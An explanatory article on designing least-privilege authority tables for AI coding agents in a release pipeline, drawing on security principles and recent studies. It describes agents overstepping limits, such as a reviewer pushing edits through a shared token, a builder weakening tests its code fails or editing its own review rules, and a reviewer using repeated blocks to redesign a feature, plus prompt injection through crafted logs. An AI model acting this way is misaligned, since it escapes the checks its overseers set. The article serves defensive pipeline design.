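# Least-privilege design for AI coding agents: limiting what reviewers, test controllers and other agents can change or release

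## What least privilege means in a pipeline run by AI agents

Least privilege is a computer security rule that gives each person or program only the authority its task needs. Security engineers have applied it to user accounts and operating systems for half a century, and it now also applies to AI agents that write software. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading files, running commands and calling outside services until it finishes a task or gives up. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its tools and carries out the actions it requests. A team can run several agents on one product, with one planning a change, another writing it, and others reviewing, testing and releasing it. The team must then decide how much authority to give each agent. An agent's authority is what it is technically able to change, approve or release, as distinct from what its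 instructions tell it to do.

### One change, from request to production

Suppose a theatre sells tickets through its own website, and the manager asks for a feature that lets customers cancel a booking up to 24 hours before the show. A planning agent writes a plan that includes a cancel button, a check on the 24-hour limit, and a new database column for the cancellation time. The plan also settles some non-technical questions, such as whether to refund the booking fee, which the manager decides against.

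The builder is the agent that writes the code. It works on a branch, a separate line of work in the code repository that doesn't change the main version. To propose merging its work into the main version, it opens a pull request. The pull request stays open for checks and review until someone merges or closes it. Each time the builder pushes more code, the pull request gains a new revision, an exact state of the code with its own commit identifier. The newest revision is called the head.

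Continuous integration (CI) runs automatic checks on each revision, such as whether the code compiles and the tests pass. The reviewer then examines the change and can stop it. For example, if the reviewer notices that a cancelled seat never goes back on sale, it blocks the pull request and describes the defect. Once the builder pushes a fix, the head contains code that the reviewer has not read, so an approval of an earlier revision would be poor evidence about this one. A version-bound approval therefore covers one exact revision and one stated action, and lapses when the revision changes. Branch protection, a set of rules in the repository, blocks the merge until it has the approvals and checks that the team requires.

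The test controller deploys the approved change to the test environment (which many teams call staging), a separate copy of the system where failures do not reach users. It tests the change there by booking seats, cancelling them, and checking whether they come back on sale. Some teams do this before the merge and others after it. The last stage is production, the live system and the data that users depend on. If an agent wipes the builder's scratch database, the team loses a few minutes. If it makes the same mistake in the test environment, the team may lose an afternoon, and in production the theatre no longer knows who has paid for which seat.

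At each step, a service such as the repository, a database or a cloud account accepts or refuses a request based on the credential sent with it. A credential is a token, key or account that the service accepts as proof of authority.

In *From Assistance to Agency*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) distinguish data-plane authority, the power to do work within a pipeline's rules, from control-plane authority, the power to change those rules, such as which approvals a merge needs or which workflow deploys where. They reviewed research prototypes and publicly documented commercial platforms and found none that let an agent change deployment policies, approval gates, rollback thresholds or workflow definitions without human approval. That finding relies on vendors' documentation, which they warn may be incomplete or coloured by marketing, and it doesn't cover systems that teams put together for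 themselves. A team that gives an agent an administrator's token has given it control-plane authority, even if it didn't intend to.

### The principles behind the limits

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for mechanisms that control access to stored information. Nobody then knew how to build a large system without security flaws, and the principles were meant to make the flaws fewer and less serious. They were offered as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a second, careful look.

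"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It gives the main benefit as limiting the damage from an accident or error, so the rule covers mistakes as well as attacks. Least privilege also shortens investigations. If a wrong refund leaves a theatre's account and only one agent can issue refunds, investigators have only that agent's log to read.

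Under fail-safe defaults, an agent starts with no access and the rules list what it may do. The opposite approach permits everything except what the rules forbid. Either list will contain mistakes, and Saltzer and Schroeder cared about how those mistakes come to light. If a necessary permission is missing, the agent's request fails and the team hears about it quickly, whereas a missing prohibition can go unnoticed until an agent happens to run the dangerous command. Prohibitions are especially hard to list for an agent with a command line, which offers many ways to delete the same file. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the safe default with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

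Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. The 1975 paper includes access at times such as start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also advises suspicion of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. A pipeline can break the principle in both ways. The theatre may have a careful release process but also a forgotten recovery script, with its own database password, that any agent on the machine can run. Or the repository may still accept an approval after the builder has replaced the approved code, which amounts to relying on a remembered check.

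### Separation of duties

Least privilege can still give one agent a lot of authority. If an agent's task is to write, merge and release a cancellation feature, a team can grant it permission to do all three without violating least privilege. Separation of duties closes this gap by preventing any actor from completing a sensitive change alone. A pipeline can also separate duties but violate least privilege, for example when two agents must both approve a release but each holds an administrator token it doesn't need.

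Saltzer and Schroeder included a form of this idea among their eight principles and called it separation of privilege, crediting the observation to R. Needham in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is more secure than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons.

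David Clark and David Wilson worked the rule out for business systems in 1987, in a paper that compared military with commercial security policy. Military policy mostly guarded secrets. A company, they argued, worries more about whether its records are right, and protects them from fraud and error by two means. Staff change the records only through well-formed transactions, which are procedures that keep the data consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does. And the company splits each operation among different people, so that one orders the goods, another records their arrival and another authorises the payment. Paying for goods that never came would then take several people acting together. One of their rules carries over to software almost unchanged: whoever writes or certifies such a procedure may not run it on production data. At the theatre, that means the builder that writes the database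 change is not the agent that applies it to the live bookings. A workshop met that October to respond to the paper, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* sums up the policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

The separation of programmers from production is older still. Lipner (1982), in *Non-Discretionery Controls for Commercial Applications*, required programmers to work on a non-production system and required a separate, controlled process for installing their programs in production. With builder agents in place of programmers, these rules describe a fair part of an agent pipeline. But access controls now get less help from other safeguards. The 1975 paper notes that contracts, ignorance and barbed wire fences can supply some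 of the protection that the computer does not. Contracts and ignorance do little to restrain an agent, because it cannot lose its job and may well know the documentation of every tool in the pipeline.

Both rules are now standard. NIST includes them in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, and in its sets of controls for moderate- and high-impact systems. Least privilege is control AC-6. In STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, the control allows users "(or processes acting on behalf of users)" only the access their assigned tasks require, and an agent is such a process. In the accompanying discussion, NIST advises organisations to consider creating additional processes, roles and accounts to achieve least privilege. In a pipeline, this most naturally means giving each agent its own account.

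Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties* reproduces the two parts of control AC-5. An organisation identifies and documents the duties that need separating, then defines access authorisations that support the separation. A written list of agent roles therefore meets only the first part. Under the guidance, the people who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. An agent that can both grant permissions and edit the logs would violate this separation.

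AC-5 is written for individuals, and its stated aim is to make abuse harder "without collusion". It fits agents imperfectly because two agents that run on the same model can make the same mistake without colluding, so dividing a task between them may give less protection than dividing it between two people. NIST is developing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system, and its proposed AI use cases cover single-agent and multi-agent systems separately.

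### Slips, misjudgements and manipulation

Agents do damage for different reasons, and limits on what they can do work better against some of these reasons than others. One reason is a slip, in which an agent runs the wrong command or runs the right one in the wrong place. For example, a test controller trying to reset the test database might find the addresses of both the test and live databases in one settings file and pick the live one.

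A misjudgement is a wrong decision that an agent makes confidently and then carries out without error. For example, the reviewer sees that a customer who cancels does not get the booking fee back, concludes that the builder forgot it, and rewrites the refund code. The tests pass, but the manager had decided that the fee should not be refunded, and the theatre starts refunding fees it meant to keep.

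Manipulation comes from outside, when someone plants hostile text where an agent will read it, perhaps in a bug report or a comment in a third-party code library. Barnes and colleagues mention crafted log messages and error outputs, which are hard to block because an agent that repairs failed builds has to read them.

Much of the defensive work on agents addresses this last problem by inspecting what the agent reads. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, objects that an action can be dangerous even when every input was trustworthy. An agent with a legitimate goal may still try to delete a protected file or reuse an earlier approval. Input filters can't catch slips and misjudgements like these, because they can happen without an adversary or any malicious input.

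Least privilege limits the damage in all of these cases because it does not depend on why the agent made the request. If the test controller has no credential for the live database, its attempt to reset that database fails, whether the attempt came from a mix-up, a wrong theory about which database was stale, or a planted instruction. However, an attacker will look for gaps in the limits, so limits that work well against mistakes may not stop manipulation.

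Separation of duties should catch many slips, since a second agent has no particular reason to repeat the first one's mix-up. Misjudgements are harder to catch, because a reviewer that reads the same ambiguous plan as the builder may well reach the same wrong conclusion. Neither separation of duties nor least privilege prevents a bad decision within the authority an agent needs for its job, so a builder that is allowed to write code can still write wrong code.

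### Why a role label is not authority

A reviewer agent is typically instructed to comment on code changes and never edit them. If the harness also gives it a command line and the repository token that the builder agent uses, it can still edit them. Suppose the reviewer finds a defect that takes one line to fix, changes the line, commits the result and pushes it. The repository's server accepts the push because the token carries write permission. The reviewer's instructions are not sent to the server, so they have no effect on that decision. The server's log also records the push under the account that both agents share, so anyone who investigates later may start with the wrong agent.

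Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" for the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and which is therefore also the unit of accountability. Two agents that share a token are one principal, however different their instructions. In the simplest machine their paper describes, a single bit in the processor's state distinguishes the supervisor program from ordinary programs. An ordinary program can switch that bit on only by handing control to the supervisor at a planned entry point, and the name the program gives itself makes no difference. Similarly, under the guidance to AC-5, organisations enforce separation of duties through account management and access control mechanisms (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, *NIST 800-53 AC-5*).

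Instructions are still worth writing well because they tell the agent what its job is, but they are a weak way to limit what it can do. Jing found that the models he tested did not reliably follow a written instruction to seek approval before dangerous actions. In the systems that Barnes and colleagues examined, safety came mainly from the pull request workflows, repository permissions and policy gates around the agents, and none had built-in safety constraints that worked independently of that infrastructure.

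One can find out what an agent in an existing pipeline can do by listing the credentials it can reach and what each service allows anyone who presents them. The list includes credentials the agent can use only indirectly. For example, an agent that can edit the file defining the CI checks can often make the CI system run commands under the CI system's credentials, which may include the key to production. The 1975 paper describes the same weakness in hardware. A register confined each program to its own part of memory, but there would be no protection if any program could load the register with any value. Similarly, a read-only token does not restrict a reviewer that can change the token's permissions.

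## Deciding what each agent may and may not do

Listing a pipeline's credentials shows what its agents can do today. To decide what they should be allowed to do, a team can draw up an authority table, with a row for each action and a column for each role, then issue credentials to match.

### Drawing up the table

The first step is to list every action whose effects remain after the agent's session ends. These effects include changes to code, database rows and deployed versions, as well as approvals, access tokens and emails to customers. Basing the list on the agent's credentials is safer than basing it on its job description, because the credentials may allow actions that nobody intended and that the description therefore leaves out.

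Each row must be narrow enough to separate harmless actions from harmful ones. At the theatre, one command might deploy to the test environment or to production depending on a single word after it, so "use the deployment tool" is too broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which developers must define least privilege, including which tools an agent can see, which arguments it passes to them, how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. The deployment command needs a limit on its arguments, with separate rows for deploying to test and to production.

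Next, the team marks which actions it can undo. It should consider an action's effects as well as whether the software can be restored. The theatre can roll back a bad release in minutes, but any refunds the release paid out have already left the account. If an agent deletes the column of cancellation times, a backup restores the column but not the times of cancellations made since the backup.

The team then assigns each action to one role or to a person. It starts with an empty table, following the principle of fail-safe defaults, and fills a cell only when a job requires it. If two roles seem to need the same action, that action may still be defined too broadly. For example, the builder and the test controller may both seem to need "write to the database" when one needs the scratch database and the other the test database. People should perform any action that the team cannot fully undo,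 at least at first.

Deciding what each agent may do can be awkward because existing roles in code and document services, such as reader and maintainer, were designed for people. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds a layer of delegations on top of those roles. A planner agent acting for a developer can then give separate, limited delegations to specialised sub-agents, such as those that write code and tests.

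Last, the team writes down what each role may not do. An empty cell withholds the authority, but someone who reads the table a year later can't tell whether the gap was deliberate. A written prohibition can include the reason, such as "the reviewer may not edit source code, because its edits would go unreviewed". This matters because agents tend to gain authority over time. Barnes and colleagues describe an agent that starts by generating patches and later gains permission to change workflow definitions or deployment thresholds. Each extension looks justified when someone proposes it, but together they can move control of releases from people to agents. If the prohibition is written down, anyone proposing an extension has to overturn a recorded decision.

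Some prohibitions apply to combinations of permissions. The test policies in *AgentCap* (2026) include rules that stop an agent from holding two permissions at once if the pair is hazardous. The theatre might apply such a rule to setting refund amounts and issuing refunds. Hazardous pairs can also form across agents, and *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for them before anything runs. Suppose the builder has no access to the live database, but the test controller runs the builder's code in a test environment where someone has left the live database password. The builder's code can then use that password to write to the live database, even though neither agent's column shows that access.

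### Five roles and ten actions

The table below applies these steps to the theatre's pipeline. The record-keeper, not mentioned so far, compares the plans, approvals and releases with what is running and reports any mismatch. All five agents also append to a shared log, which the table leaves out.

| Action | Can the team undo it? | Planner | Builder | Reviewer | Test controller | Record-keeper | Person |
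|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Edit source code | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Edit tests | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Edit pipeline settings | Partly | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Block a change | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Merge to the test branch | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Deploy to test | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
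| Merge to main | Yes, until release | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Deploy to production | Partly | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Write production data | Often not | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

Five agents and ten actions make 50 possible permissions. If all five agents share one administrator's credential, they hold all 50, whatever their instructions. The restricted design grants only six. The planner has one, the builder two, the reviewer one and the test controller two. The record-keeper has none, and only people can take the other four actions.

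The builder's permission to edit tests is the most debatable of the six grants, because the builder could weaken a test that its own code fails. But without that permission, it couldn't add tests for new features. This design allows the edits despite the risk and relies on the reviewer to read changes to tests as closely as changes to code. A team that doesn't trust its reviewer to do this could let a separate agent edit the tests instead.

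A team can end up with all 50 cells without deciding to. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports experiments in which sub-agents of three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, inherited their parent's permissions. A developer who starts one agent with a personal token and asks it to create a planner, a builder and a reviewer may therefore get three roles with identical authority. A single policy for the whole task does not fix this, because it cannot give two agents different authority (*Authority Is Not a String*, 2026).

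### Why people keep the pipeline settings

Nine of the ten rows are data-plane authority. The exception, editing pipeline settings, is control-plane authority, and an agent that has it can remove the limits set in the other rows. A reviewer that could change the settings could remove the approval requirement, and every later change would pass with one fewer check. Barnes and colleagues treat the control plane as the most urgent problem for a similar reason: a single compromised change there can affect later releases.

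Every public system they examined also keeps the settings under human control, although they chose representative examples and did not review the field systematically. They found plenty of evidence on how agents contribute code but little on how agents handle releases. The case for keeping control-plane authority with people therefore rests mostly on the damage a mistake there could do, and much less on any measured rate of mistakes.

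An agent can still propose changes to the settings for a person to examine and apply. But the file defining the CI checks often sits in the same repository as the source code, so a credential that lets the builder write anywhere in that repository lets it change both. The team therefore needs a separate rule for the settings files.

### How many actors must err

With the shared credential, a single agent can send a bad change to users. The builder can write faulty refund code, merge it and deploy it. The record-keeper can do equal harm by cleaning up rows in the live database that turn out to be bookings.

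In the restricted design, faulty code from the builder reaches users only if four actors err: the builder writes the fault, the reviewer fails to block it, the test controller misses it in the test environment, and a person merges and deploys it. If one person merges and another deploys, five must err. This assumes that the repository prevents merging while the reviewer's block is in place, and that nobody deploys without a test result.

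Some other mistakes can cause harm when fewer agents err. Suppose the planner mistakenly writes that customers get the booking fee back, and the manager approves the plan without noticing. The builder implements the plan correctly, the reviewer finds that the code matches the plan, and the test controller confirms that the fee is refunded. Only the planner and the manager have erred, but the theatre loses its fees unless someone questions the plan before release. The table limits only the agents, so a person with the password to the live database can also delete bookings alone.

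Counting actors also overstates the protection when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewer, the test controller and the person each miss one bad change in ten. If their misses are independent, one bad change in 1,000 gets past all three. If the two agents always miss the same changes and the person's misses are still independent, one in 100 gets through. Nobody has measured these rates for a pipeline like the theatre's.

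### How MewDesign divided the work

MewDesign, which sells an AI design product, has published an account of a similar division. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents that work on the live product's code. The agents don't message each other. Each one starts when the records on GitHub, which hosts the repository, meet a stated condition. It then reads the current state of the work, acts, and writes its result back. The company calls the path to its test environment "Preview" and the path to production "Master".

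| Agent | Job | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Issue Planner | Investigate issues and publish one plan of limited scope | Write the code, or approve its own plan |
| Approved Builder | Implement the approved plan and open pull requests | Widen the scope, reuse an old approval, or merge release branches |
| Preview Guardian | Review the newest revision against the plan and the checks | Silently rewrite unrelated branches or branches it doesn't own |
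| Test Release Controller | Merge an approved revision to the test path, deploy it and verify it | Deploy to production, or treat an accepted request as a finished deployment |
| Master Reconciler | Bring the records into line after people complete a production release | Merge to the production path, or authorise a production release |

The division is close to the theatre's, although the restriction on the Guardian is narrower than a ban on editing code. People approve each plan and each revision that goes to the test environment. Only people may merge to the production path, release, run database migrations (changes to a database's structure), write to production data, make traffic changes, force-push (which overwrites a branch's history) or carry out destructive clean-up.

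People also keep payment and permission logic for themselves. The company defined this limit by subject as well as by type of action, because editing code is otherwise the builder's job. The theatre could do the same by splitting "edit source code" into two rows, one for refund and payment code and one for all other code.

Pang and colleagues audited the pipeline's records as of 23 July 2026. They found 50 GitHub comments with the agents' standard markers, spread across 26 issues and pull requests and all created within about 55 hours. Fourteen recorded plans, 17 recorded a phase of work or an agent's temporary claim on a task, seven recorded reviews, five locked an exact revision for testing, and seven reported test evidence. All five locked pull requests were candidates for a test release. Three went ahead, and each time the controller confirmed the result from a source other than the deployment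 request. The other two stopped before the merge.

The audit gives reasonable evidence that agents with divided authority can carry real changes as far as a test environment, but much less evidence that dividing authority prevents damage. It covers one product over a short period and has no comparison group, such as a single agent doing the same work with full authority. It also did not measure attempts to get round the restrictions. All the authors work for MewDesign, and the system's main designer also extracted and analysed the records. Pang and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and make no claim about productivity or general safety.

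They also report that the automation writes to GitHub through a person's account, so the authorship records cannot reliably separate the agents' comments from human ones. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, GitHub treats the agents and that person as one principal. The five roles therefore depend on the harness and, for some prohibitions, on instructions alone. A separate check found one agent whose operational ownership did not match its declared responsibility, and the company did not activate that agent until someone had corrected the mismatch. This kind of check, comparing the table with the actual configuration before switching an agent on, takes little effort.

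### When another role is worth adding

Pang and colleagues argue that splitting a job between two agents adds little if both start on the same condition, read the same material, have the same authority, and use the same checks and stopping rules. They accept a new role when there is a real boundary, such as a difference in authority, evidence, waiting or recovery.

The theatre's test controller qualifies as a separate role because it has the authority to deploy and the reviewer does not. A security reviewer might qualify because it has different evidence, if it reads reports on known flaws in third-party libraries that the ordinary reviewer never sees. A second reviewer with the title "senior architect" would not qualify, because it reads the same code and the same plan as the first.

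Waiting and recovery are less obvious reasons to separate agents. The builder finishes its work in one session, while the record-keeper may have to wait two days for a person to release the change. Keeping the builder running for those two days would leave its write permission active when it has no work to do. This is a reason to have a separate record-keeper, even though it holds none of the ten actions. Jobs may also need different repairs after an interruption. A builder that crashes halfway can throw away its branch and start again, but a test controller that crashes halfway must first find out whether the deployment happened, or it may deploy twice.

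### Whether a model can draw up the permissions

Filling in a table like this is tedious, and a team may be tempted to ask a model to do it. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a version of that job. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic command-line tasks. For each one, a model reads the task and the environment, then writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. Human reviewers checked the correct permissions for each task. The benchmark also runs programs to test whether the agent can finish the task under the policy and whether an attack succeeds.

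The models often left out permissions that the task required and, in the same policies, granted access that was sensitive or that the task never used. A team therefore can't correct the policies just by telling the model to be stricter or more generous. More reasoning time did not help either. It made each model more consistent in its own type of error. Some wrote broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others wrote tight ones that broke the task.

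Yan and colleagues suspected that the models were trying to do two jobs at once, finding everything the task needs and rejecting everything else, so they split the work into two passes. First, the model simulates the task step by step and lists every access it might need. Then it checks whether the task requires each entry and how sensitive that entry is. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested. A person filling in the table by hand could work in the same order.

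Models do much better when they choose from a list. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gave six frontier models ready-made grants, or sets of permissions, that were each sufficient for the task, and asked for the one with the least additional authority. Xu calls a grant minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only part of what it allows. The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. This is compatible with the earlier result because Xu's models could not leave out a necessary permission or invent one that doesn't exist. A team that wants a model's help should therefore have it choose among grants that someone has already confirmed are sufficient.

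Even then, there may be no single smallest grant. Xu built tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, and found two or more competing minimal grants for about 30% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, and for 3.2% of the Google tasks. One Google task was to read information about projects in BigQuery, a data analysis service. One minimal grant for it allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something, and another allows 565, 61 of which change something. The first allows fewer operations and the second allows fewer changes, so the choice depends on which risk worries the team more. In 22.1% of the 1,708 decisions, the models chose a grant that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which leaves the choice of risk to someone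 accountable for it.

Another approach is to train the model to use less authority. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and penalised it for using more authority than a task needed. On 500 other tasks, the share of attempts that it completed safely rose from 64% to 98%, and the share with excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. These figures probably overstate the typical result, because they come from the best of three training runs, chosen on a subset of the same 500 tasks. The other two runs reached about 86% safe completion on that subset. The trained model still exceeded its authority in 23 attempts, which supports Tu and Tu's conclusion that such training does not replace permission gates and sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment).

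A team can test whether each permission is necessary by running the same task with and without it. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, removing one requested permission at a time, to find malicious instructions in the rule files that coding agents read. It detected all 314 attacks in its tests and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless rule files. The same method would work on the authority table, but the test runs must include failures. Otherwise, a permission that the test controller needs only to roll back a failed deployment will look unnecessary.

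*Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a compromise between a fixed table of permissions and a model that writes its own. Someone declares beforehand which extra permissions a task may need. The agent can request these while it works but cannot create new ones, and each permission ends when the part of the task that needed it ends. In the paper's example, an agent changes a timeout setting in one file and must carry the change over to a second. It can request access to the second file because the declaration includes it, but a request for an unrelated notes file fails.

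People are also unreliable at writing permissions, particularly when they can postpone the decision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. One group wrote rules in advance that set certain kinds of agent action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In that group, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond the user's request, 133 of them after a person had approved. Professional developers may do better, and the study covered everyday digital products, not release pipelines. Still, a team that writes "ask a person" in most cells of its table has put off most of its decisions until someone is busy and wants the work to continue. The theatre's table sends only four of its ten actions to people, which leaves them more time to consider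 each one.

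## Setting up a reviewer that can block a change but not redesign the product

The theatre's authority table allows the reviewer only to block a change, not to edit it. If the reviewer wrote a fix, it would be the author of that code, and the pipeline has no other reviewer to check it. The test controller would still run the code in the test environment, but it might have no test for a problem the reviewer introduced. Returning a defective change requires another builder run and another review, even though a reviewer that finds a defect often knows how to fix it.

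Reviewers that rewrite code can break working programs. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, and a second model read each draft and returned a final program without running it. When GPT-5.5 reviewed drafts by Claude Opus 4.7, it repaired three failing programs but broke 13 working ones, and the pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. When the roles were reversed, Claude repaired 26 programs and broke five, and the pass rate rose from 71.6% to 89.7%.

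The second result is weak evidence for letting a reviewer edit, because Claude passed 91.4% of the problems when it wrote alone, at about half the cost of using both models. If a reviewer is good enough to rewrite the builder's code, the team would probably do better to make it the builder. Xiang and colleagues did not test a reviewer that sends comments back to the writer, so their experiment shows the risk of edits but not how much banning them would help.

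Contest problems also come with a full statement of what the program must do. Product requirements are rarely that complete, and some of the gaps concern product intent, meaning what the product should do for its users. The theatre's manager decided to keep the booking fee on cancelled tickets, perhaps because the card company charges the theatre either way. That reason isn't in the code, but the person who approved the plan knows it and will have to answer the customers who complain. Pang and colleagues report that people at MewDesign chose and clarified product intent, and resolved cases where the evidence couldn't distinguish an ambiguous requirement from a failure. A reviewer that settles such a case alone is making a product decision.

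### What the reviewer can see and use

The reviewer needs tools to open files, search the repository, and read the plan, the changed lines and the CI results. Strict read-only access would stop it from writing and running its own tests, which is often the best way to confirm a suspicion. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, let their reviewers write files and run commands inside a sealed container, a disposable environment with no internet access except to the model. A team can do the same by letting the reviewer change anything in a copy of the repository that the harness deletes afterwards, but nothing outside it. Permissions set outside the model have to enforce this limit.

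A reviewer that can't edit code directly can still change it by suggesting ready-made fixes. Copilot code review, GitHub's AI reviewer, attaches suggested changes to some of its comments, and a developer can commit one or several of them with a few clicks. The reviewer is still the author of that code. At the theatre, the reviewer therefore describes the defect and how to reproduce it, and the builder writes the fix. If someone commits a suggestion, a different reviewer should read the result.

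The reviewer should also start in a new session, without the conversation in which the builder wrote the code. Pang and colleagues list "correlated review" among the failures they designed against, because a reviewer with the builder's premise and context may simply repeat the builder's conclusion. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes a company's working review system, Kleene, which starts each reviewer agent without the conversation history of the agent that called it.

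The measured benefit of a fresh context is small. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, and compared several ways of reviewing them. A model reviewing in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct. The same model reviewing in the session that produced the work scored 27.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is also confounded, because only the same-session reviewer could see the original request. A fresh context adds little overhead, so it is worth having, but a team shouldn't count on it to make the reviewer independent.

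The reviewer judges the change against the approved plan. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without an external specification, a reviewer can only check the code against itself. The theatre's reviewer could then confirm that the refund code runs and is consistent, but not whether the refund should include the fee. But when Song withheld the requirements from reviewers, F1 rose by two to three percentage points for the two weaker models and barely changed for the strongest. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and many of the planted errors, such as wrong facts and contradictions, are visible without any requirements, unlike a mistake about what the code is meant to do.

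*SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark of 350 pull requests with comments by human reviewers, found that adding unstructured file content made models worse at finding problems that depend on the surrounding code. So the harness should give the reviewer the plan, the changed lines and the check results first, and let it look up other files as needed.

The builder must not be able to change the rules used to review its work. Copilot takes its review instructions from files in the repository, and GitHub states that it reads them from the branch under review. This makes new instructions easy to test, but it also lets a builder edit the review guidance in the same pull request that the guidance will govern. The builder could do this without meaning to weaken the review, for example while tidying a document that says to look closely at refund code. The theatre therefore keeps its approved plans and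 review rules where the builder has no write access.

### Three outputs with different effects

The reviewer can return three kinds of finding, and the harness treats each one differently.

| Output | What it must contain | What happens next | Example at the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking finding | A line of the plan, a failed check or a stated rule, and evidence that the change violates it | The change cannot merge | "The plan puts cancelled seats back on sale. After a test cancellation, seat C14 still shows as sold." |
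| Comment | A preference, with a reason | The builder may act on it or ignore it | "This function would be easier to read as two functions." |
| Design objection | A problem with the plan itself | The plan's owner decides | "The plan keeps the booking fee even when the theatre moves the show." |

If the reviewer finds no reason to block a revision, it records which revision it read. The record lifts the reviewer's hold on that revision and does nothing else. A conditional approval, such as "Fine, provided that the builder fixes the seat count", counts as a block because the condition has not been met.

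Shen and colleagues used a similar rule in their experiment. Their prompt allowed the reviewer to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional defect. Remarks about style, security, performance and complexity counted as feedback and could not block a change. If the theatre copies this prompt but wants the reviewer to block code that writes card numbers to a log, it must add a rule that says so. The list of rules is a pipeline setting, so people maintain it.

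Design objections need their own route because reviewers often present them as defects. Across all settings, the models in that experiment rejected correct changes 27 times. Most of these false alarms objected to behaviour that the project's official fix shares, and which the maintainers had therefore accepted. (Models classified these findings and no person checked the classification.) Under the three-output scheme, such an objection would go to the maintainers as a question, and the change would proceed to the test environment while they considered it. The person who later releases the change would see any unanswered objections.

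The harness can check part of this mechanically. It can confirm that a cited line exists in the plan or that a cited CI check failed, and downgrade a finding without a citation to a comment. It should treat garbled output as no verdict and keep the change on hold. The two smaller models that Shen and colleagues tested produced garbled output in 15 of their 540 reviews.

The harness can't check whether the citation supports the verdict. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) examined models that converted Python 2 programs to Python 3 and then reviewed their own work. Several correctly explained how division differs between the two versions, but then said that a program broken by that difference behaved as before. Asking for longer explanations isn't a safe remedy, because more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more often, according to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026).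 A short test that fails on the current revision is better evidence than a paragraph of reasoning, and the reviewer can write such a test in its disposable copy.

### How a veto becomes design power

A reviewer that cannot edit code can still redesign a feature by blocking changes until the builder complies. For example, the theatre's plan calls for a button that cancels a booking. The reviewer blocks the change because a customer might press the button by accident, so the builder adds a confirmation page. The reviewer blocks it again because the page doesn't ask for a reason, then a third time because the reason isn't saved in the database. Each demand sounds like a defect, and the builder complies because its task ends only when the change merges. By the fourth round, cancelling takes three screens, and the manager who asked for a button finds out in the test environment.

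The citation rule would have stopped the first of these blocks, as the plan has no confirmation page. But plans also contain phrases like "easy to use", which a determined reviewer can cite to justify almost any preference. The builder therefore needs to be able to contest a finding in writing, with its own reference to the plan. Not every product supports this. GitHub says that Copilot doesn't see replies to its comments and may repeat dismissed comments when it reviews a change again. This is only a nuisance with Copilot's default reviews, which can't block a merge, but if a reviewer with a veto worked the same way, the builder would have to comply.

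The theatre limits how far this can go by letting the reviewer block a change only twice. The second review covers only the findings the reviewer has already raised and the code that has changed since. If the reviewer still objects, or has found something serious that it missed the first time, the pipeline stops and a person decides. The plan's owner handles disputes about what the feature should do, and a developer handles disputes about whether the code works. That person reads the plan, the finding and the builder's answer, then upholds the block, overrules it or amends the plan. The harness counts blocks per plan rather than per pull request, so the builder can't reset the count by opening a new pull request.

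Two rounds is a judgement, and a team with large changes might choose three. The limited evidence available favours short exchanges. Song cites an earlier preprint of his in which a second round of review by the same model produced 62% more false positives and found no more of the real errors. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its reviewer looked again at unchanged work, so it is only weak evidence about a builder that pushes a fix between rounds.

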